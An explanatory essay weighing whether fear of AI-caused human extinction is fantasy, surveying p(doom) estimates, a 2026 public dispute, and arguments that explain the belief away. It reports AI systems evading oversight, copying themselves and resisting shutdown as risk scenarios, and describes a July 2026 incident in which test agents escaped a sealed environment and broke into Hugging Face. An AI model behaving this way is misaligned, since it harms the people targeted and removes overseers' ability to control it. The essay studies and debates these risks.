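# Is fear of AI extinction a fantasy? How to assess confident predictions of doom

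## The extinction claim, and what critics mean by calling it fantasy

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI), and some who study it from outside, think that future AI systems may kill every human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea at book length in *Superintelligence* in 2014. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers, executives and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller whose title gives their conclusion. Critics, some of whom have worked on AI for decades, call this fantasy. They mean several different things by the word, some of which could be true while others are false.

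### The claim in three steps

The argument starts with superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many people who worry about extinction expect AI to do much of the work of building it. Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation can help design the next. This is called recursive self-improvement. Progress may then become too fast for the people in charge of it to keep up.

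Next, the system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Instead of writing a modern AI model line by line, engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. They cannot simply read off from those numbers what the model will aim at in a new situation. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, call the mismatch between intended and actual goals misalignment. One form of it is specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions in a way that defeats their purpose. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, stresses another route, in which a system with a goal derives intermediate goals of its own. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his warning that such subgoals could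 lead the system to get rid of people even if no human wished for that. It could do this without malice, because people were in the way of its goals.

The last part of the claim is that humans cannot stop the AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives the usual reasons: a powerful system might evade oversight, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. It would not need a body to do harm. Hinton's examples, in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, are chaos caused "just by talking to people", cyberattacks, and the design of biological viruses.

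Losing control of AI need not lead to extinction. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population from which civilisation could eventually recover, and "existential" for harm from which it never could. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, and a permanent loss of human power over the future is another. People worried about AI do not always distinguish the two, but the careful ones do. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better methods, he *expects* them to lose control of it for good, and that in that case most people *could* die. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes both statements. He is confident about the loss of control but much less so about the deaths, and he writes of "most people"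 dying rather than everyone.

### Concern, certainty and the numbers in between

Someone can take all three steps seriously without thinking that they will happen. AI safety concern is the view that advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe, at whatever probability. The confident doom prediction is the much narrower claim that AI will almost certainly cause human extinction if development continues, so an objection may refute the prediction without refuting the concern. Yudkowsky and Soares make the confident prediction, but Hinton and most of the other well-known researchers who have estimated the risk do not.

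P(doom) is a person's stated probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand on rationalist internet forums and spread to the press in 2023. Axios has collected several of the figures below, and the others come from interviews and posts by the people themselves.

| Person | Stated p(doom) | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta | under 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity, which he calls less likely than an asteroid doing so |
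| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry | about 3% (July 2025) | "doom", which he discusses as literal extinction |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" |
| Paul Christiano | about 50% (2023) | humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
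| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 95% | "doom", usually quoted without a date |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom", usually quoted without a date |

These people are not all answering the same question. Christiano's 50 per cent estimate is conditional on someone building powerful AI, and it includes every way of ruining the future afterwards; he put the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20 per cent. Hinton has also given two figures, and a newspaper could accurately report either. In 2024 he said that his own impression was above 50 per cent, but that he came down to 10 to 20 per cent after allowing for the opinions of others.

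However, different definitions cannot explain the whole spread of estimates. LeCun puts the probability of doom below 0.01%, and Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%. They are about equally confident, so if one estimate needs a great deal of evidence to justify it, so does the other.

### What a probability means when it rains

Weather forecasts are the easiest way to see what such figures mean. Suppose it rains in a town on 90 days of the year. The base rate of rain, which is how often it occurs in a set of past cases, is then 90 in 365, or about 25 per cent. Someone who knew nothing else about tomorrow could sensibly give that as the chance of rain. But suppose tomorrow is in November, when it rains on 12 days out of 30, or 40 per cent. Suppose also that the barometer has dropped sharply since noon, and that rain has followed 70 per cent of such drops. Each of these sets of past cases (all days,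 November days, days after a sharp drop) is a reference class. Tomorrow belongs to all three, and they give different answers. Forecasters generally want the class that most resembles the case at hand, as long as it contains enough cases to estimate a rate.

Suppose the forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain and the day stays dry. This does not refute her, since her forecast allows for three dry days in ten. To test her, we can collect all the days on which she said 70 per cent and check whether it rained on about 70 per cent of them. A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. If it rains on a quarter of days, someone who says 25 per cent every day will be well calibrated but will not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Still, nobody should take a poorly calibrated forecaster's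 percentages at face value.

Extinction by AI has no past cases, so there is no base rate until someone picks a reference class, and that choice can settle the answer in advance. The rate of human extinction is zero among technologies that people once feared, but species that encountered a much more capable newcomer have fared worse, and neither reference class is obviously the right one.

Checking calibration does not help either, because one event cannot show how often a forecaster is right. If three people put the chance of extinction by 2036 at 0.01, 10 and 95 per cent, they give survival a probability of 0.9999, 0.90 and 0.05 respectively. If humanity survives, that outcome favours the first forecast over the second by only 1.11 to 1, but over the third by about 20 to 1. Survival would therefore count strongly against the confident prediction of doom but barely against the 10 per cent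 forecast, though being hard to refute does not make the 10 per cent figure well supported.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

Few people outside the field had reason to care about p(doom) until September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. In a post on the social network X explaining his resignation, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that this was not a marketing stunt (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026), he thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's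 staff understood them but raced ahead anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. The post had over 150 million views within two days (Fortune, 2026).

The resignation stayed in the news because people who still worked at Anthropic agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment science (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks, who said he was writing in a personal capacity, added that more senior employees were more worried.

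Coxon's sentence gives a date, the end of the decade, but no probability, while Hubinger's gives a probability for a later date, about 2036. The press soon combined the two claims. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) wrongly reported that an Anthropic researcher had forecast a better than 10 per cent chance that everyone would die before the next football World Cup. The mistake matters because someone could find 10 per cent by 2036 defensible and 10 per cent by 2030 absurd.

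Hinton discussed Hubinger's figure on the BBC programme *Newsnight* on 9 September. NDTV reports that he called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" and thought it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1 per cent. He also said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate, because humanity has never before created beings that may soon be smarter than itself.

Marcus (2026) responded quickly with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, addressed to the CNN presenter who had interviewed Coxon. Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted his testimony about what people at the two companies believe, but denied that technical staff have any special insight into how the rest of the world works, including wars. His main objection was that even if machines are superintelligent and want to take over, someone still has to explain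 how this leads to the death of every human being. Marcus wrote that he had never seen anyone who predicts extinction do so with sophistication, and he judged the attempt in Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best so far but still unconvincing.

Four days later, the science writer Philip Ball published *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026). He found Coxon and Hubinger sincere and the journalists who interviewed them hopeless. He complained that nobody had asked Hubinger where his number came from. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, Coxon pointed to a recent hacking incident, and Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether he had anything else.

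Both sides cite the July 2026 incident. A group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment the company had meant to be sealed and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, treats this as a small, real case of what people worried about AI have long described: agents single-mindedly completing a task, with no malice and no regard for the law. Ball follows the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, that its engineers had left a route to the internet open by mistake, and that they could have shut the agents down at any time had they been watching. Both accounts can be true. Negligence explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack,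 which is the kind of behaviour the second step of the extinction claim concerns. The third step concerns whether humans could stop such a system, and the incident offers much less support for that step if Mitchell is right that the engineers could have shut the agents down.

### Six charges in one word

Marcus's subtitle includes the phrase "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", and Ball's headline uses the same noun. Together, they and the other critics of that autumn use the word to make at least six charges: that the scenario is impossible, that it is too remote to matter, that it is speculation without evidence, that it comes from psychological need, that it serves commercial interests, and that it distracts from present harms.

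The strongest version of the charge is that AI extinction is impossible, but few people say so outright. Grady Booch, an American software engineer, comes as close as anyone. He puts p(doom) at about zero and compares it to the chance that all the oxygen in his room will move to one corner and suffocate him, which is physically possible but too unlikely to plan for. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) also gives a flat "No", arguing that nothing AI does happens entirely without human beings. But the column draws on research from RAND, an American policy research institute, that is less certain. Michael Vermeer and his colleagues there examined extinction by nuclear weapons, pathogens and manipulation of the climate. They found that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints, but also wrote that such threats "cannot be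 ruled out".

Critics who call extinction remote may mean that it is unlikely or that it is far off. Axios quotes LeCun calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which is a claim about the odds. Marcus is also talking about timing. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon", though he presumes that superintelligence will come eventually. Neither claim shows by itself that the risk is too small to matter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Shapira in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives* that he could not say AI would never do away with people, only that it was "very unlikely". Yet he had signed the 2023 statement that called for the risk to be a global priority. A critic who thinks an unlikely extinction can be ignored must also explain how small a chance of losing everyone is small enough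 to ignore.

Critics press the complaint about evidence hardest. Vermeer, in the Los Angeles Times column, calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. Ball thinks Hubinger's figure has no basis. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford and the author of a book on prediction, says in The Irish Times that estimates vary widely "because we are clueless". This is a serious objection to any precise figure, and the spread from 0.01 to 99.99 per cent is good evidence for it. But it applies to low figures as much as to high ones. Just before that remark, Véliz discusses a panel of superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions) and other experts, which put the chance of AI extinction this century at 0.38 per cent. She judges that the panel is probably closer to the truth than a group with a much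 higher figure. She couldn't know that if she were clueless about the probability. If she has reasons for preferring the low figure, then people are less clueless than she says, and those reasons can be debated.

Marcus's version of the complaint is more useful because it specifies what people who fear extinction would have to supply, which is a credible path from a hostile superintelligence to the death of the last human being. In a July 2025 post, *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he explained why he thought such a path was hard to find. He argued that humans are genetically varied, spread across the planet and resourceful, so even an engineered plague would probably leave survivors. Yet in the same post he raised his own estimate of the chance of extinction from "vanishingly unlikely" to perhaps 3 per cent, after watching Elon Musk's company xAI fail to control its chatbot Grok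 while Musk talked of building robots by the billion. In 2026 he writes of absurd fantasies, but he is objecting to the timetable, the quality of the argument and the effects of making it, and has not claimed that extinction is impossible.

Some critics ask why people believe the extinction claim rather than whether it is true. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball suggests that the belief flatters the believer. He writes that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and that its leaders now seem to believe the myth themselves. On that view, AI is dangerous because their genius made it. His September article quotes Kate Devlin of King's College London on the "primal fears" that such warnings stir in their audience. The computer scientist Cal Newport offers a cultural explanation. As Singal reports it, Newport holds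 that apocalyptic talk from AI leaders reflects how Rationalists (members of a movement, founded by Yudkowsky, that aims at clearer thinking) have always talked about AI, and need not reflect anything the leaders have seen in the laboratory. Singal replies that a group's oddness is no reason to discount its claims. He is right about that, but part of Newport's point survives. If these leaders would have said the same thing whatever the laboratories found, outsiders can learn little about the findings from their warnings.

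The bluntest charge is that AI companies promote fear of extinction for profit. Paris Marx, a Canadian critic of the technology industry, makes it in the title *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World So It Can Fill Its Pockets*. The Los Angeles Times column calls the practice "doom-bragging" and applies the term to reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors warned of "existential risks to humanity". The column also offers more ordinary explanations, including prudence, which is a strong explanation because American law requires companies to disclose risks in such a document. In Coxon's case, at least, the charge fits poorly. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested.

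The last charge, distraction, is about the consequences of talking about extinction. Ball lists fraud, deepfakes, the violation of artists' copyright and AI-generated images of child abuse, and cites the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe for the view that talk of extinction can serve as a smokescreen for such harms, whether or not anyone intends it to. The Los Angeles Times column adds job losses and the environmental damage done by data centres. Marcus goes further and blames a decade of doom talk for making the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, since investors take "this could kill everyone" to mean that the product is highly capable. All of this could be true even if the warning were accurate. The charge therefore bears on how much attention extinction should get, and counts against the claim itself only when combined with one of the other charges.

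Hinton accepts much of the charge about evidence while disputing others. He told CNN that people who give probabilities of this kind are "really just making a wild guess", and he said much the same on *Newsnight* about the figure he was defending. But he rejects impossibility, since he thinks a superintelligence could get rid of people in countless ways, and he rejects remoteness, since he considers 1 per cent foolishly low. He doesn't treat the subject as a distraction either, and wants researchers to work on designing systems that will not want to harm anyone. As for money, he resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. Hinton already concedes that his 10 per cent has no method behind it, and a critic who proves this has not yet shown that the number should be lower.

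## Explaining the belief away: religion, fiction, wishful thinking and sales

Critics of figures like Hinton's have their own ideas about what produces them: a hunger for apocalypse, old science fiction, the needs of a company about to sell shares, or a circle of colleagues who all think alike. Each of these is the start of a debunking argument, which attacks a belief through its cause instead of examining the reasons for it. In full, the argument runs:

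1. X caused the belief.
2. X would have caused the belief whether or not it was true.
3. So the belief is unjustified.

### What a debunking argument can do

Suppose a man believes it is three o'clock because a station clock shows three, and a porter then tells him that the clock stopped last week. It would have shown three whatever the time was, so he has lost his reason for the belief. But concluding that it *isn't* three would be the genetic fallacy, which is inferring that a belief is false from where it came from. He should go back to what he would have thought if he had never seen the clock.

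The same goes for warnings about AI. Suppose a woman who knows little about the subject thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and an engineer at an AI company then warns her that it is. If nine in ten engineers would give this warning when the danger was real, and only one in ten when it wasn't, she should raise her estimate to 50 per cent. Now suppose she learns that engineers profit from sounding alarmed, so that six in ten would give the warning even if there were no danger. Her estimate should then be about 14 per cent. If engineers would be equally likely to give the warning whether or not the danger was real, she should go back to 10. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The more likely a motive makes people to give a false warning, the weaker the warning is as evidence. Even if it turns out to be no evidence at all, she should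 return to her original estimate rather than drop to zero.

Debunking has much less force against an argument that a reader can check for herself. Whether engineers can read a model's goals off its billions of numbers, for example, doesn't depend on who makes the claim or why. But a speaker with a motive can mislead her by presenting only the arguments for one side, even if each is sound. Some steps in the extinction argument, such as how likely a system is to escape human control, also rest on judgement, so she still has to trust the speaker. If the speaker gives only a p(doom), with no reasoning to inspect, she can rely only on that trust, which a debunking argument can damage.

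### An apocalyptic religion

LeCun compared the fear of AI to religion in 2023, when he was still at Meta. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book on the backlash against technology companies, quotes him as calling it nearly "indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion", with an omnipotent being that doesn't exist. In October 2026 the online magazine Arc Digital said that a small group dominates the technology industry's thinking about safety "with a certainty and devotion resembling religion".

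Fear of AI extinction does resemble religious belief, but a debunking argument also has to show what caused the fear. The obvious candidate is a human appetite for stories about the end of the world, but neither LeCun's remark nor Weiss-Blatt's article contains evidence that this appetite produced the belief. That explanation would also have to account for why some estimates change with events. Marcus, for example, raised his after watching xAI fail to control Grok. The comparison with religion works better against people who are nearly certain, and certainty is part of what Arc Digital complains about. It fits Hinton less well, because he calls his own figure a wild guess.

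Weiss-Blatt also predicts that if the catastrophe never comes, the people who forecast it will not admit they were wrong, because doomsday cultists don't question their own predictions. Much of the authority of that idea about cults comes from one book.

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages. She said they had warned her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and had promised to collect her followers by flying saucer beforehand. The psychologists and several paid observers posed as believers, joined the group and waited with it. Neither the saucers nor the flood arrived. Early that morning Martin reported a new message, that God had spared the world because her group had spread so much light. According to the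 book, members who had shunned publicity now rang the newspapers, and the core of the group believed more firmly than before. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with the facts. He thought that believers who have given up too much to admit a mistake try to win converts to reassure themselves.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. He worked from Festinger's papers, which became available in early 2025, according to an article on the history site Bunk. He found that the group was recruiting hard well before the flood was due. Martin's most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor, and his wife Lillian. Charles had sent an announcement of the flood to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to the book, apparently none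 of them printed it, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*. Festinger and Schachter's own notes describe Laughead telling five visiting boys that only 144,000 people would survive, in "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids".

Kelly also found that the researchers had strengthened the faith they were studying. One observer told the group about a dream in which a luminous man had saved her from a flood, and Martin took this as independent confirmation. Martin had decided that Riecken was "Brother Henry", who had high spiritual rank, and Riecken played along. On the night the saucers failed to appear, he mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said that he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had cut all his ties and could not let himself doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation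 of Festinger's theory. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message saying that the flood had been cancelled. The group soon broke up, and none of the 24 volumes of teachings that Martin's later followers compiled defends the prophecy.

Other researchers looked for the same effect elsewhere. Kelly lists studies of a Pentecostal group (1962), a Baha'i group (1983) and the Jehovah's Witnesses (1970 and 1989). None found that a failed prediction led to a burst of recruitment, and in all but the first, the failure harmed the movement.

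Kelly overstates one part of his case. His evidence that Martin recanted is her remark to the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a spaceman to pick her up physically. Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps the lifting had been spiritual. These sound more like reinterpretations than recantations, and reinterpretation is roughly what Festinger expected of believers. Both gave up the dated prediction and stopped trying to win people to it, but they kept the larger belief that had made it plausible, that messages were coming from space.

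Commenters on LessWrong, the rationalist forum that Yudkowsky founded, pointed out that on Kelly's account Festinger's team fits the theory better than Martin's followers do, since the researchers' prediction failed and they then tried to convert everyone else to it. In the same thread, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, they noted that Yudkowsky had relied on the book for an essay about how groups change their beliefs.

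The most famous evidence that prophets of doom never back down is therefore weak, and Weiss-Blatt's prediction needs other support. If Martin's story has a lesson for AI, it is that a prophecy with a date is easier to disprove. Yudkowsky's and Yampolskiy's figures usually have no date attached, so they cannot fail on a particular day as her prophecy did.

### Borrowed from science fiction

The West Coast Stat Views post *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) traces the fear of AI to postwar science fiction. One early example is a minor Arthur C. Clarke story published in *Playboy* in 1965. In such stories, a sufficiently complex system spontaneously develops superintelligence, along with vengefulness, a need to dominate and an overpowering instinct to survive. The blogger attributes this to anthropomorphism and to the needs of the plot, since a story requires a villain who wants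 something. He thinks people who expect AI to bring a golden age draw on the same fiction, and he sees their quarrel with the doomsters as one between sects.

Some academics write about AI as if it were a character in such a story. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, found by searching two databases of scholarly journals in September 2024. A considerable share of those papers tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious or sentient. One author stipulates that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality", and another divides the future into before and after machines become self-conscious. If a prediction of doom depends on machines becoming conscious, and nobody gives a reason to expect that, it is reasonable to suspect that the prediction comes from fiction.

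But Bareis and colleagues note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, and their review of journals left these out. *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us all* (O'Connell, 2026) retells Bostrom's best-known illustration, in which a stationery company instructs a superintelligent AI to make as many paper clips as possible, and the AI converts all available matter, including people, into paper clips. O'Connell, who spent months among Bostrom's admirers for a book, never believed the story and saw in it a rationalism so extreme that it amounted to a kind of madness. Still, the machine in the story does not awaken, is not vengeful and has no wish to rule. It would resist being switched off only because it could then make no more paper clips. Whether real systems would behave like this depends on how engineers train them, and finding a story with a similar plot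 does not answer that question.

Fiction sometimes predicts a technology correctly. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and conceived of a nuclear chain reaction the following year. His reasons for thinking a chain reaction was possible came from physics rather than the novel, and other physicists could check them without having read Wells.

Neither the blogger nor Bareis and colleagues measured whether science fiction makes people afraid of AI. *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (2025) tested nine psychological predictors of a related belief, that intelligent aliens exist, among 6,114 people. Exposure to material about UFOs was the best predictor. Anxiety made very little difference, and science fiction did not appear in the final model of people's own beliefs. The whole model explained less than 14 per cent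 of the variation between people. Fear of AI may work differently, and a correlation cannot show whether UFO material creates belief or believers seek it out. But if science fiction matters so little to belief in aliens, a popular subject of the genre, critics should measure its effect on fear of AI before using it to explain that fear.

### A savvy sales pitch

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still sell the product. OpenAI and Anthropic are both eyeing trillion-dollar stock-market listings. Companies worth that much need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and no technology sounds more powerful than one that could end civilisation. Serazio suggests that an AI capable of that would surely also be able to handle everyday tasks such as email.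 Weiss-Blatt had said much the same in 2023 about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. She drew on the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who had argued that alarm about disinformation on Facebook helped the company sell advertising, because advertisers want a machine that can persuade anyone of anything.

The motive exists, but whether it caused the belief depends partly on which came first. O'Connell heard the same warnings in San Francisco, London and Oxford just over a decade ago, when AI was still an abstract idea to most people and no company had a chatbot business to float on the stock market. In 2016 Altman said that when his friends got drunk they discussed ways the world might end, including AI attacking people. He added that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, gas masks and a patch of land in Big Sur that he could fly to. He is unlikely to have stockpiled gas masks to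 promote a chatbot that his company released six years later, although potassium iodide protects against radiation, so AI was evidently not his only worry.

Ball, in *Prospect*, blames the industry as a whole for imposing the extinction story on everyone else. This is hard to accept, because he traces the warnings to Bostrom's 2014 book and to the physicist Stephen Hawking, and neither man ran an AI company. The industry took up a story that outsiders were already telling, though Ball may still be right that it has since found the story useful.

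These dates rule out chatbot sales as an explanation, but not fundraising. Weiss-Blatt reports that Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and that his foundation supplied €3.5 million of its €4 million in funding in 2021. She thinks worse of people who make their living from the alarm itself than of Altman, who at least has a product. An institute with that mission and that donor would find it hard to announce that the danger had passed, so its warnings deserve less weight for the same reason that a company's do.

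Some of Serazio's evidence counts against the idea that warnings of extinction are a sales pitch to ordinary customers. The themes he found in more than seventy AI commercials include efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, and in the ones he describes, AI organises a book club and writes a child's fan letter. When companies advertise to the public, they promote convenience. Serazio also calls AI deeply unpopular, so warning people that it might kill them seems unlikely to win them over. Investors and recruits may well react differently, but the warning also invites regulation, since the Los Angeles Times complains that politicians have rushed to propose limits on AI research.

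Serazio also does not claim that the companies would issue their warnings whether or not the warnings were true. He allows that the risks can be real, so he has described how companies benefit from the belief without showing that this benefit caused it.

### Who joins the field

A group can end up with lopsided opinions without anyone lying or making money. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this has probably happened with AI. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief every day. Someone who thinks AI is that powerful can rationally conclude that it might do terrible harm. In the smaller world of AI safety, they write, a high p(doom) has become a way to signal identity and commitment. They suspect a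 similar bias among forecasters, because forecasting overlaps with effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good that has long worried about AI. People with a high p(doom) may also be more inclined to take up forecasting.

Selection can make a belief much more common in a field than outside it, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose one student in twenty believes that AI may kill everyone, and these students are ten times as likely as the rest to go into AI safety. About a third of the field's recruits will then hold the belief before they do any research. An outsider who counts each worried researcher's opinion as the product of a separate investigation will count too many, because some were already worried when they joined.

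Narayanan and Kapoor add that such a bias would be hard to detect. If election forecasters leaned towards incumbents, a few elections would reveal the bias, but extinction forecasts get no such feedback. They cite a 2022 tournament as evidence that people keep the views they arrive with. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about existential risks, and few changed their minds, even though the organisers offered money for persuasion.

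This argument is better than the religious or the literary one, because it describes an ordinary process and doesn't assume anyone is a fool, but it is mostly conjecture. Narayanan and Kapoor did not measure what people believed before they joined, and the tournament's result also applies to the unworried, who were just as free to change their minds. The part about forecasters fits that tournament badly. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38 per cent, well below the median AI expert's 3 per cent, so if fear of AI had drawn the superforecasters into forecasting, it had little apparent effect on their answers.

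Selection probably works in both directions at the AI companies. People who expect AI to be a disappointment are unlikely to apply for jobs there, and people who expect it to kill everyone have a good reason not to apply, or to resign as Coxon did. Each such resignation makes the remaining staff look calmer. Employees are therefore likely to overestimate how powerful AI will become, compared with the rest of the population, but they could be either too afraid of it or not afraid enough.

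### The same test for disbelief

People can also dismiss the risk for reasons unrelated to whether it is real, and money is the easiest of these to find. Weiss-Blatt asks who gains from fear of AI, but the people she quotes against that fear include LeCun and another employee of Meta, which had its own reasons to dislike a pause in AI research. LeCun had an interest in calling the danger imaginary, just as Altman had an interest in calling his product fearsome. These interests don't show that either man is wrong, but a reader who discounts Altman's claims because of his interest should discount LeCun's equally.

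Wishful thinking is harder to assign to one side. Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that what people want influences what they predict. Most people want to go on living, which should lower their estimates of the risk of extinction. Ball thinks the idea of having built something so dangerous flatters AI's makers, which would raise their estimates. Bareis and colleagues borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have instead of today's. Almost any belief about AI can be matched to some wish, so finding one shows very little. Critics would need some sign that the wish produced the belief, such as an estimate that didn't change when the evidence did.

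Another source of disbelief is the habit of expecting tomorrow to resemble today. A columnist in The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* writes that every new technology since the printing press has set off a panic among the elite, "yet the world still turns". He could have written that even the day before an extinction, and nobody could write it afterwards. The world's survival so far is therefore not enough to show how dangerous AI is, although the number of earlier warnings that came to nothing might be. He also trusts AI companies to be careful because an escaped chatbot would ruin them, but OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 and the company is still aiming for a trillion-dollar listing.

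### What people give up

If people's statements are weak evidence of their beliefs for all these reasons, their conduct may be a better guide. Coxon left before his shares vested and Hinton gave up his job at Google, so it is hard to see either as a salesman. But Charles Laughead was plainly sincere about the flood that Dorothy Martin predicted, and it never came. He lost his job at a university health centre for preaching it, and a court considered whether he was sane enough to keep custody of his daughter. Sacrifice can rebut the charge that people are lying about the danger of AI, but not the religious explanation or the argument from selection, because both already assume that the believers are sincere.

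A company's actions are weaker evidence of what it believes than an individual's are. Musk signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for an immediate pause in developing more powerful AI, and started his own AI company the same year. Calling for a pause requires little sacrifice until everybody agrees to it. A laboratory that holds back a finished product gives up revenue, which is stronger evidence of worry, but it might be worried about hackers, lawsuits or embarrassment rather than extinction.

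People who say AI might kill everyone keep building it, and this is the most awkward behavior to explain. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* states the objection in its title. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blames ideology. He thinks the companies' commitment to superintelligence has made them incapable of reform and their staff "far too weird" to act reasonably. Véliz told The Irish Times that technology executives, with their fortunes and bunkers, may think themselves safer than they are, and that the people who carry most of the risk don't make the decisions, much as in the banking crisis of 2008. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff keep building AI because they don't trust any rival to be as careful.

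How well these explanations work depends on the probability. Someone who thought that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone would gain nothing by building it more carefully than a rival, and no bunker would help. At 10 or 25 per cent, builders can tell themselves that their care will lower the risk, or that the likely benefits are worth it. So the fact that the companies keep building is strong evidence that their leaders reject the confident doom prediction, but weak evidence about whether they believe the figures they give. If Amodei means his 25 per cent, the objection in Current Affairs' title applies to him more strongly than if he is exaggerating to impress investors.

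## Whether people who know the technology worry more

People who cannot check the extinction argument themselves may want to know what those who understand AI think of it, but the answer depends on what counts as understanding. Engineers who train models know how quickly the models are improving and what they still get wrong. Safety researchers study how models fail, including how they come to pursue goals that nobody gave them. But the extinction claim also depends on whether governments, armies and companies could stop a hostile system, and whether it could reach the last survivors. Training a language model teaches people little about these questions, as Marcus objected to Coxon. The same objection applies to an engineer who feels sure that society will cope.

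In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk of AI extinction among superforecasters, who are skilled at predicting world events, was about an eighth of the median among AI experts.

### What 111 experts believed, and what they had heard of

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at whether the experts who worry least also know least about AI safety. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) replied. Roughly two thirds of them were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives six of these, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here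 means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
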